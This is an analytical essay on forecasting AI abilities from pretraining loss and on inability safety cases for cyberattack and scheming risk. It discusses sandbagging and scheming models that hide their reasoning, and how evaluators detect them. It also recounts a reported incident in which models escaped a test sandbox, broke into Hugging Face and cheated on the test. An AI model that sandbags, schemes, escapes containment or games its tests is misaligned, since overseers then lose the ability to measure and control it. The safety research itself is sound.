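The important comparison is among OpenAI's own models, and the public ECI ranks them in the same order as Anthropic does. The result therefore depends little on Anthropic being a competitor with its own view of how useful loss is, or on its testing Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in their public one, as 凤凰网 notes. The ECI's 90 per cent interval is 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5 and 145.3 to 148.5 for o3, so the gap is well outside the margin of error. The step from Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet is less certain, since the interval for 3.6 runs from 129.9 to 138.7.

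A change of tokenizer doesn't explain the pattern either, because all four OpenAI models in the table came after OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's chart may not correct for that switch. If so, the flat stretch could hide some progress at that point.

These figures rule out a fixed ratio between gains in ability and reductions in loss. From GPT-4o to o3, the AECI rose 22 points while loss fell by 0.002, which could be a rounding error. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores 176.4, the AECI rose 27 points while loss fell by 0.141. A forecaster who applied the ratio from the first pair to the second would have overestimated the gain by a factor of more than 50.

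### How reinforcement learning raises scores without lowering loss

Loss and ability diverged partly because the published loss is for the base model, so it leaves out anything that reinforcement learning adds. The matching losses of GPT-4o and o1 suggest that OpenAI built both on the same base model or on two very similar ones.

Suppose a base model attempts a mathematics problem 64 times and gets 3 right. In post-training, a program checks the answers, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the tokens in the 3 successful attempts. After many thousands of problems, the model normally uses the kind of working that used to succeed only occasionally. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge, which post-training lets it access.

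The most useful habit that models learned in this way was to reason at length before answering. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out intermediate steps lets it use more computation than an immediate answer would allow. It can also build on earlier steps and check its work. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. It reaches the correct answer in about 12 per cent of attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). If it learns to check every step and corrects four in five of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 98 per cent and its success rate to about 67 per cent.

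None of this would show up in a loss test, because the test text is fixed and the model has to give a probability for each next token without first writing any notes of its own. According to the summary by overfeed.news, OpenAI also says that written reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training matches GPT-4.5, which it assumes had $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training. By the Hoffmann formula, a tenfold cut in compute at Chinchilla's size raises the loss from 1.94 to about 2.04. Reasoning training could therefore make up for about 0.1 of loss on that text, which is as large as many of the differences that loss forecasts try to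 predict.

### A faster fall in loss, but no matching jump in scores

Loss started to matter again in 2026, when it began falling much faster. Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the unreleased model. In their fit, loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

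Anthropic's curve bends more gently. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, by about 0.025 a year from then until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by about 0.043 a year from then until the internal model in November. The last rate compares a released model with an unreleased one, so it may be a little too high. METR also finds a faster decline at Anthropic in 2026, though it is less distinct than OpenAI's.

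If loss tracked general ability, capability scores should have sped up at about the same time. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index. The ECI had sped up once before, while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI dates that change to April 2024, when the best score began growing 90 per cent faster, and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

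In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist breaks down the ECI trend by company. The 2024 speed-up appears only in OpenAI's models, while Anthropic's came in late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled, and did so only once. nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups were caused by large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later, but admits that the data for a single company are sparse. If this explanation is right, ability improved faster because post-training changed, and a record of pretraining loss would not have shown it.

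Public scores up to June 2026 are evidence against a change in the index's growth anywhere near as large as the one in loss, but they don't rule out a modest one. A straight line through Epoch's six record scores from September 2024 to August 2025 rises by 14 points a year and gives about 162 when extended to 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5, with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If growth had doubled in mid-February, the expected score would have been between 166 and 167, just outside the interval. If growth had increased by half, the expected score would have been about 164, too close to the original trend to tell the two apart. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also point out in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities at this level are becoming harder to measure.

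On 5 December three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this in a lightly reviewed note. As Techkoll summarises it, models differ in how well they predict text and how well they use extra output tokens, such as those used for reasoning. The ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so scores reflect both abilities. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI's earlier gains came mostly from better use of tokens and its 2026 gains came more from better prediction, while their combined effect grew at a fairly steady pace.

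This hypothesis would explain the data, and other work supports one of its predictions. If loss reflects what a model can do before it writes anything, it should match performance on tests that forbid written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that it does, and finds a strong correlation between base-model loss and the later model's ability without written reasoning. But the hypothesis requires a coincidence. For the total to stay on trend, gains from token use must have slowed at about the time that gains from pretraining sped up, and by a similar amount. That could happen if a company moves researchers and computing power from token use to pretraining, but nobody has shown that OpenAI did.

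Another possibility is that the bend in the loss curve is temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after two years of failing to scale up pretraining. The bend roughly coincides with a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. That would be enough time for a large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months, and OpenAI could have used that run to apply the accumulated improvements at a larger scale. gw doesn't insist on this explanation but treats it as the default.

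Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to gw's reading. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the contrast between the two companies may be partly due to OpenAI's flat years, since Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026. A company with no backlog to catch up on should show a gentler bend, and Anthropic does. But Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster, so catching up is probably not the full explanation.

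There is also some doubt about the measurements. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is unlikely. Ord has also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without making them better in general. In a November 2026 post, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov checked this on models with public weights. Losses on code, web text and a mixture of other material correlated strongly, and the results changed little whichever one Ivanov used. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's training data could differ from that of the public models.

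### What the faster fall does to warning time

Suppose a developer wants to prepare for the abilities that a further 0.05 fall in loss might bring. That fall would take 27 months at the old rate of 0.022 a year, but just under 4 months at the new rate of 0.156. At four to ten times the old rate, which is METR's range, it would take about 3 to 7 months. Human trials of uplift can last months, so at the new rate a model with a loss 0.05 lower could arrive before a trial of the current one has finished.

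If gw is right, the long-run average is a better guide than either rate. The loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.23 from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or 0.057 a year. At that pace, a fall of 0.05 takes ten or eleven months.

The choice of rate matters because OpenAI has named a range where it expects new capabilities. According to overfeed.news, the company says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68. Its unreleased model is at 0.732. At the fast rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the long-run average, these would take about 7 and 11 months, and at the old rate 17 and 28. The possible dates run from early 2027 to early 2029. OpenAI has also said that an avalanche of fundamental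 advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, so progress could exceed even the fast rate.

Nobody knows what capabilities a model would have at 0.70. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. OpenAI observed the mathematical results at 0.76 once it had a model at that level. "Transformative" is also too vague a forecast for a safety case, which has to establish whether the next model will be able to break into a power company.

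### Forecasting ability by other routes

One remedy is to keep loss and add a term for everything that happens after pretraining. Ivanov took 19 public reasoning models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and release dates from January 2025 to July 2026, and adjusted their losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted this formula:

ECI = a + b × (base-model loss) + c × (release date)

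Release date is a proxy for improvements in post-training. Of two models with the same loss, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best score among public models rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress (52 per cent, interval 35 to 75) didn't depend on lower loss.

The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, much more than loss does in the table above. But that figure comes from the same 19 models used to set the formula's coefficients, and Ivanov did not test it on later ones. He also warns that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models. Their developers could improve post-training faster or slower than the makers of public models do, and a calendar date would not reflect that difference.

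Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did not use loss to forecast the abilities of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* compares six methods on 38 models. Some predict a test score directly from compute or release date, while others first predict a measure of general ability. The researchers chose a method that predicts a model's Elo rating, a score based on people's preferences between pairs of answers, from its release date, then converts that rating into a success rate on agent tasks. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The top score by then was about 81 per cent, from Claude Opus 4.5. An error of 6 points a year ahead is respectable, particularly since they had feared that ignoring gains from longer reasoning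 would make the forecast too low.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fits an S-shaped curve to the upper edge of thousands of models' scores at each level of compute. This suits safety work better than an average because the edge reflects the most effective post-training anyone has applied so far. On most kinds of test, a curve fitted to older models still roughly matched the edge for newer ones. In mathematics the edge kept rising, so the older curve underestimated what later models could do with the same compute. Reasoning training has also helped a great deal in mathematics, which suggests that the method is least reliable when post-training is improving quickly.

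Compute has become a weaker basis for such estimates. 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and he considers total training compute a much poorer guide to ability than loss is. A compute curve based on older models would set the ceiling on the newer models' ability too low.

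The simplest method, extending the index by date, has worked surprisingly well lately. The line through Epoch's record scores up to August 2025 predicted the record ten months later to within half a point, although Epoch revises its scores, so a forecaster at the time would have had slightly different numbers. The method fails when the trend changes. Epoch's figure for models without reasoning training is a gain of 6 points a year. Extending that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 gives about 142 for June 2026, about 20 points below Claude Fable 5's score. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, three months after the starting point.

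## The inability argument, premise by premise

However a developer forecasts ability, the forecast's most direct use in a safety case is to support an inability argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) explains this kind of argument with a robber and a diamond. You might trust a robber to leave a diamond alone because he is in jail, or because he is firmly committed to the law. But if he is an infant who can't walk yet, you don't need guards or an opinion about his character. Someone who makes an inability argument claims that the model, like the infant, couldn't cause the harm, even if anybody could download it and remove every restriction.

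Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked the argument out in detail for cyberattacks. Theirs is the full version of the template published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute. Taken together, the two papers give an argument with five premises:

1. The developer has listed every route by which the model could lead to serious harm.
2. A model that fails the proxy tasks lacks the ability to follow those routes.
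3. The model scores below the danger threshold on the proxy tasks.
4. The tests brought out the model's full ability.
5. Later tools and fine-tuning will not lift the model over the threshold.

If all five are true, serious harm is unlikely whatever the model or its user wants.

### From a list of attacks to a set of puzzles

Goemans and colleagues describe each route to harm by its attacker, method and target. In their main example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The attacker might be a data analyst with $1,000, a few weeks to spare and little knowledge of security, who wants to break into a power company. With the model's help, the analyst could become as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience.

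No developer can list every combination of attacker, method and target, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing the easiest ones. If the model can't help with those, they reason, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. This works only if people and models find the same things easy. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that they do. A language model also trained on genomic data, for example, might spot biological threats that people miss.

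A developer cannot list and test kinds of attack that nobody has seen yet. Goemans and colleagues propose that the developer watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. They admit that the harm could come faster than the response, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Monitoring is sensible, but a developer who relies on it accepts that nobody can show in advance that the list of attacks is complete.

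Next, evaluators turn the analyst's attack into tests they can run safely. The template uses capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. One set of puzzles tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Evaluators could choose puzzles that the model is bad at, particularly if their employer wants to release it. Testing skills separately may also fail to show what the model can do when it combines them.

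Research on biology shows that a proxy can be a poor guide to the real task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes two studies. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage task. This mismatch is reassuring because the proxy suggested more danger than the laboratory trial found. It doesn't contradict the second premise, which concerns models that fail the proxy. But an evaluator can't assume that proxies will always overstate the danger.

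*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes first checking that the proxy predicts performance on similar tasks that are safe to run. For example, researchers could require it to explain more than a quarter of the variation on tasks they had not used for fitting. A proxy could pass that test and still leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty when the proxy stands in for an attack on a power company.

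Developers can't tell from training loss whether their list of routes is complete, which depends on how well they understand attacks. Nor can they tell whether the puzzles resemble real attacks, which depends on how practice systems compare with real ones. Even a perfect forecast of puzzle scores therefore wouldn't establish by itself whether a model could carry out a real attack.

### Staying below the threshold

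An invented example shows where loss can help. Suppose apprentices with only a search engine solve 40 per cent of the puzzles, and analysts with the model's help solve 15 per cent, so the current model is well below the threshold. Before training the next one, the developer can predict its base-model loss and convert that into a puzzle score. A forecast of 18 per cent would be reassuring. With a forecast of 37 per cent, the actual score could easily reach the threshold, because errors averaged 4 points even in Bhagia and colleagues' fairly favourable conditions.

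A low hacking score is no longer a believable premise for the leading models. CSIS recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models taking an internal cybersecurity test exploited an unknown vulnerability, got out of their isolated environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Clymer and colleagues had already rated the inability argument as potentially strong but unlikely to work for very capable systems, because a model that could automate half of a large economy's cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too.

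Developers can still use the argument for weaker models, and in areas where harm requires more than software. CSIS points out that a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges. Whether the argument holds depends heavily on which attacker developers assume, since a well-equipped laboratory may need only the help that a novice couldn't use.

The tests must also have brought out the model's full ability. They would underestimate it if the evaluators used poor prompts or the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

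Even then, the result may not last, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5 per cent of a common type of memory bug on a test called CyberSecEval 2. Google's Project Naptime then gave the model better scaffolding, meaning software that helps it use tools and work through a task, without changing its weights or pretraining loss. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71 per cent of the bugs at the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

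Clymer and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this reason. The developer tests the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, sees how difficult a version it can complete, and argues that later improvements won't enable it to do the dangerous task itself. A loss-based forecast can estimate the model's capability before those improvements, but the developer has to estimate separately how much others will improve it.

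Ivanov estimates that among public models of equal loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise 6.9 points a year, which suggests roughly how large the margin must be. If a model starts at 140 and the danger begins at 150, that rate would use up the 10-point margin in about 17 months. But one new training technique could use it up at once, as the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 shows. The problem is worse for a model with public weights because the developer can't recall it, so the margin has to cover everything anyone invents later.

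Goemans and colleagues suggest that tracking loss as models grow gives some evidence against a sudden jump in ability. That is true of jumps that come from pretraining, but tracking loss would not have revealed the jump from GPT-4o to o1, which did not come from pretraining.

### How much a failed test is worth

Barnett and Thiergart object to individual premises, and they also think tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound, because no one has a principled way to tell whether the model could have done more.

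They also doubt that evaluators can forecast dangerous abilities from precursors, which are easier abilities that should appear first. A precursor may appear too late to be a useful warning, or at the same time as the dangerous ability. Du and colleagues found that scores on general exams and on school mathematics began to rise at about the same loss, which supports this worry, although they weren't testing it.

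Barnett and Thiergart make an exception for misuse, where evaluators only need to know what an attacker could get the model to do. If they are better than the attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, their failure is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. They may have a version of the model without safety training, and they can fine-tune it for attacks, so a competent team should easily outdo an analyst with $1,000. Both advantages disappear if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations are good enough anyway. Evaluators can't make a similar comparison with a misaligned model acting alone, which might use abilities that none of them knew how to bring out.

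Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures how much evidence testers provide when they fail to elicit harmful behaviour, by comparing the chance of that failure if the model is dangerous with the chance if it is safe. If a team would elicit harmful behaviour from 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of safe ones, it would fail with 10 per cent of dangerous models and 90 per cent of safe ones. One failure therefore cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark designed to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.05 per cent needs about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence.

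So failed tests can be strong evidence of an upper limit if the testers would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. But the 90 per cent figure is an illustration, and nobody knows the real one for a new model. A team could estimate it by trying its methods on models already known to be dangerous, but the new model may differ from those.

I think Barnett and Thiergart's objection has most force near the threshold.

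Clymer and colleagues use GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, as their example of a model with a large margin of safety. Nobody worries that it will break into a power company. No single test proves that it can't, but even with the better tools and training that people have developed since, it doesn't come close to being able to. When a model is just below the threshold, an ordinary improvement in testing could put it above.

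### Counting every opportunity as an attempt

For harm to occur, someone or something must have the opportunity, make an attempt and succeed:

expected harms = opportunities × attempt rate × success rate

The inability argument sets the attempt rate to 1, treating every user as an attacker and every model as trying its hardest. This assumption strengthens the argument because the developer needs no evidence about anyone's intentions, and if the assumption is wrong, the true risk is lower.

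The assumption matters little when the attackers are people, since few people want to attack a power company. Suppose 100 malicious users each try once, with a success rate of 1 in 10,000. The expected number of break-ins is 100 × 1 × 1/10,000 = 0.01.

Now suppose the worry is that the model itself will attack, and that it carries out a million jobs as an agent. If every run counts as an attempt, keeping the total at 0.01 requires a success rate of 1 in 100 million. Testing can't get near that. When a tester sees n failures in a row and no successes, the 95 per cent upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 failures the limit is 0.3 per cent, which is compatible with 3,000 break-ins in a million runs. Getting down to 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million failures. (Even the case of the 100 users would take 30,000.)

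Published test results often provide less evidence than they appear to. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines companies' reports of zero or near-zero successes. One OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported 0 per cent may not mean zero successes if the company doesn't give the number of trials or explain its rounding.

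Extrapolation can help get more out of small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test query will produce the unwanted behaviour, then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. Their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The probabilities provide information that a record of failures leaves out, because a query with a 1 in 50,000 chance of a bad answer will almost always look harmless if you try it once. The method would be harder to apply to a break-in that takes hundreds of actions, because the probability of the whole sequence is itself hard to estimate.

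### Splitting the attack into steps

Another way to reduce the number of tests is to divide the attack into steps. A break-in might involve finding a weakness, exploiting it, gaining wider access and reaching the control system. Testers can start the model at each step, with the earlier ones already done, and see how often it succeeds. If it has to complete all four steps in a single attempt, the success rates multiply, so a rate of 1 in 100 at each step gives 1 in 100 million for the whole attack.

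The table shows how many failed tests would support that figure with 95 per cent confidence, depending on how many steps the model nearly always fails. The tests are divided equally among those steps, and the model is assumed to pass all the other steps.

| Steps the model nearly always fails | Success rate required at each | Failed tests needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
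| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 460 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

With four hard steps, then, the inability argument needs few enough tests to be practical even for a million runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends largely on whether a failure sends the attacker back to the start. In its example, testers record ten failures at each of four steps and want 97.5 per cent confidence that the risk of a completed attack is at most 1 per cent. The result covers 169 attempts at individual steps if each failure wipes out all progress, but only 10 if the attacker keeps its progress. Real intruders do keep some of their progress, such as a stolen password. By the paper's formula, the 300 tests in the last row would rise to more than 4 million if a million attempts could all build on one another.

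The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't skip a step or take another route, and that no step is easier in real use than in the test. These are the old problems of incomplete lists and imperfect proxies, and more tests of the same kind won't solve them.

Splitting the attack into steps helps least with the most concerning models. The models in the July incident found a vulnerability, gained wider access and moved between systems. If a model can reliably do three of the four steps, the inability argument depends on the fourth, and the tester again needs 300 million failures.

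A low attempt rate would then lower the risk as another hard step would. If the model attacks in 1 run in 10,000, and 1 attack in 10,000 succeeds, a million runs again give 0.01 expected break-ins. About 30,000 tests could support the 0.01 figure, if the model never attacks in 15,000 ordinary jobs and always fails in 15,000 trials where testers tell it to attack. If the developer had only the 0.3 per cent limit on the success rate from 1,000 failed attacks, the attempt rate would have to be below about 1 in 300,000 to reach the same figure. Either way, the developer now relies on a claim about the model's propensity to attack, which a forecast of its abilities can't provide.

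### Copies that act alike

Multiplying these rates is valid only if the events are independent, and copies of one model may not behave independently. They have the same weights, so whatever leads one copy to attack may lead thousands to do the same. Suppose a model always attacks when it meets a particular piece of software, which 1 customer in 1,000 uses, and never attacks otherwise. A tester who runs 15,000 jobs without that software will see no attacks, and will learn no more about this problem than from a single job. In a million jobs spread evenly among customers, there will be about 1,000 attacks.

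Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a simple example of how a shared cause can make multiplying the steps' success rates give the wrong answer. In their example, a hidden condition is present in 1 attack in 10,000, and every step succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Each step, tested from a fresh start, therefore succeeds 1 time in 10,000. For a two-step attack, multiplying gives 1 in 100 million, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000 because the same condition makes both steps succeed.

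The same thing could happen with attempts and successes. A model that attacks only when it notices an easy target will rarely attack, but its attacks will succeed far more often than attacks that testers order against typical targets. The formula for expected harms still holds if the success rate is the rate for attacks the model would actually make.

### Two inability arguments about scheming

The most worrying case of copies acting alike is a model that hides its aims until it has a good opportunity. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They divide the risk into three factors:

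P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

The middle factor concerns the model's goals, and Balesni and colleagues think the science is too immature to base a safety case on that factor. They propose two inability arguments that don't depend on it, one for the first factor and one for the last.

The first argument is that the model can't scheme. To scheme, it would have to recognize that someone with opposing goals can interfere with its plans. It would then have to choose a response, such as playing along for a while or evading oversight, and be able to carry it out. This argument is unusual because it uses a model's lack of ability to show that the model won't attempt something. If a model can't form or carry out a covert plan, the argument holds whatever the model's goals are.

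But it doesn't rule out harm that needs no covert plan, such as damage from a misread instruction. Balesni and colleagues add that someone could fine-tune a model to insert weaknesses into software, even if the model couldn't have come up with that plan itself.

The second argument is that the model couldn't cause serious harm by scheming, even if nobody tried to stop it. This is the ordinary inability argument with the model as the attacker. It requires some tests that evaluations of human misuse tend to leave out, such as whether the model can sabotage AI research or persuade powerful people to take extreme actions.

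Balesni and colleagues try both arguments on an imaginary agent that prepares training data inside an AI company. The agent might tamper with data for a model that processes invoices, so that some payments go to an account the agent controls. They suppose that the agent does well on tests of open scheming and shows some ability to disguise its reasoning. The first argument then fails, because nobody will always be watching that reasoning. They also suppose that the agent succeeds about half the time when testers order it to carry out the payment attack in a simulation, so the second argument fails too. At that success rate, a company that used the agent for 100 datasets could keep expected harms to 0.01 only if the agent attacked fewer than 1 in 5,000 datasets.

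Google DeepMind has published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argues that a misaligned AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm, stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and uses tests to argue that the model doesn't have both. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, question whether severe harm requires such stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't prove that a scheming model would escape notice, but they show that one change can get through ordinary checks and cause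 severe harm without stealth.

The reviewers found that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on DeepMind's own stealth tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They also point out that the argument relies partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are working to increase because it makes models more useful. They therefore want a safety case of this kind to state what behaviour would make it invalid.

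## How assumptions about trying enter a capability claim

DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro, like every inability argument, relies on tests the model did badly on. A bad result is good evidence of inability only if the model was trying to do the task, which raises the question of what counts as trying. Philosophers have long debated how ability relates to trying.

### The conditional analysis of ability

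A woman reading in a deckchair can swim, although she isn't swimming, because she would swim if she tried. The conditional analysis turns this thought into a definition:

S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to do X.

Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces the idea back to David Hume. G. E. Moore's 1912 version was about what S would do if S chose to. This was a problem because people do many things without choosing first. Trying is less demanding, since trying to do something is usually the same action as doing it, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds.

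Keith Lehrer and Roderick Chisholm raised the best-known objection in the 1960s. In Kittle's version, someone offers a bowl of red sweets to Larry, who has a pathological aversion to them. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but the aversion makes him unable to try. The definition implies that he can take a sweet, even though it seems he can't.

The definition also excludes some real abilities. A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses is still able to make putts like that. People also ascribe abilities to things that can't try. Kittle's examples include a detector at the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists hoped would be able to detect the Higgs boson.

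Some philosophers now treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view inherits some of the old problems. The analysis can be useful for testing models even if these problems remain unsolved, but each has a counterpart in that testing.

### What could count as trying

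*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a definition that the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed for machine learning: a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they don't assume that models have desires or intentions. On their account, a model tries to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The model is able to do the task if there are some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. A single attempt therefore can't settle whether a model has a capability, and failure on a clumsy prompt doesn't rule it out.

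They suggest changing the question to see whether the answer changes. If you ask a model for 23 + 34 and it replies 57, replacing 23 with 24 should change the reply, but asking for "the sum of" the numbers should not. If the prompt had also told the model to reply 57 to everything, it would still reply 57 after you changed the numbers, which would show that its output was never directed at adding. The same method exposes memorised answers. Evaluators who follow this account discard the outputs that weren't directed at the task and calculate the success rate from the rest.

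Other researchers define capability without any such condition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that the model produces a correct output. A task counts as feasible if that probability is above one threshold and as practically impossible if it is below another, much lower one. This is easier to measure because nobody has to judge what an output was aimed at. Leaving lucky successes aside, the two definitions are related by

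test score = (share of questions attempted) × (success rate when attempting)

A score of 6 per cent could come from a model that attempts every question and gets 6 per cent right, or from one that attempts a tenth of the questions and gets 60 per cent of those right. More questions of the same kind would make the estimate of the score more precise but would not distinguish between these cases.

### Three reasons for a low score

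A base model has learned to continue text, so when it sees an exam question it may write another exam question. Suppose it does this for 140 of 200 questions and answers the other 60, getting 45 right. Its raw score is 22.5 per cent, and its success rate on the questions it attempted is 75 per cent. The raw score counts unattempted questions as failures, while the success rate may be too high because the model may have answered mainly the easy questions. If it would have got 20 per cent of the others right, its success rate on all 200 would be 36.5 per cent. Evaluators can address this by putting a few questions with their answers at the start of the prompt, so that the natural continuation is an answer. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such examples affect whether the model tries, whereas asking it to reason step by step affects how often it succeeds when it tries.

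A model trained to refuse dangerous requests also gets a low score on dangerous tasks. Refusal training usually leaves the ability in place, and a little fine-tuning or an unusual prompt can bring it out. The conditional account fits this case well because the training changed how often the model tries but left its success rate when trying about the same. A definition based only on the probability of a correct output would make the task look impossible for the model until somebody found the right prompt.

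Larry's problem returns if no prompt ever gets the model to make an attempt, although it would succeed if it made one. For safety purposes, whether the model counts as able depends on what an attacker can change. If attackers can only send prompts, a refusal that never fails protects the power company as well as inability would, but attackers who have the weights can train the aversion away. An inability argument is supposed to hold even when anyone can download the model and remove its restrictions, so under that argument the model has to count as able.

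The hardest case is a model that holds back on purpose. It is like a pupil who works out every sum correctly and then writes down a number one too low. His answers change when the numbers change but not when the wording does, so he passes the check for trying to add, and an evaluator would conclude each time that he tried and failed. A better explanation is that he knows the right answers, since only someone who knew them could miss them so regularly, but the evaluator has to think of looking for it.

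*Propensities Please* (2026) explains that sandbagging is harder to detect than most misbehaviour because it is a shortfall from what the model can do, which may be unknown. In one of its experiments, researchers instruct a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests. They then compare its answers when the questions are asked plainly with its answers when a note says that a high score would lead to the ability being removed. The answers to the plain questions show what the model can do, provided it makes a full effort on them.

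Chisholm, trying to repair the conditional analysis, allowed that someone can do X if trying to do something else would bring X about. This matters for safety because a model asked to find out why a program crashes might produce a working exploit without trying to attack anything. An evaluator who counts only deliberate attacks would discard that exploit, although it would be just as useful to a criminal. Checking what a model was trying to do is therefore a good way to interpret its failures, but evaluators should still count successes it wasn't aiming for.

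### The assumption in premise 4

The fourth premise of the inability argument, that the tests brought out the model's full ability, thus includes the claim that the model's outputs in these tests were directed at solving the puzzles. This claim is narrow and doesn't cover the model's goals in general or what it would do with access to a power station. Whether it is true depends mostly on the prompt if the model is a base model, but it depends on the model's motivation if the model might hold back.

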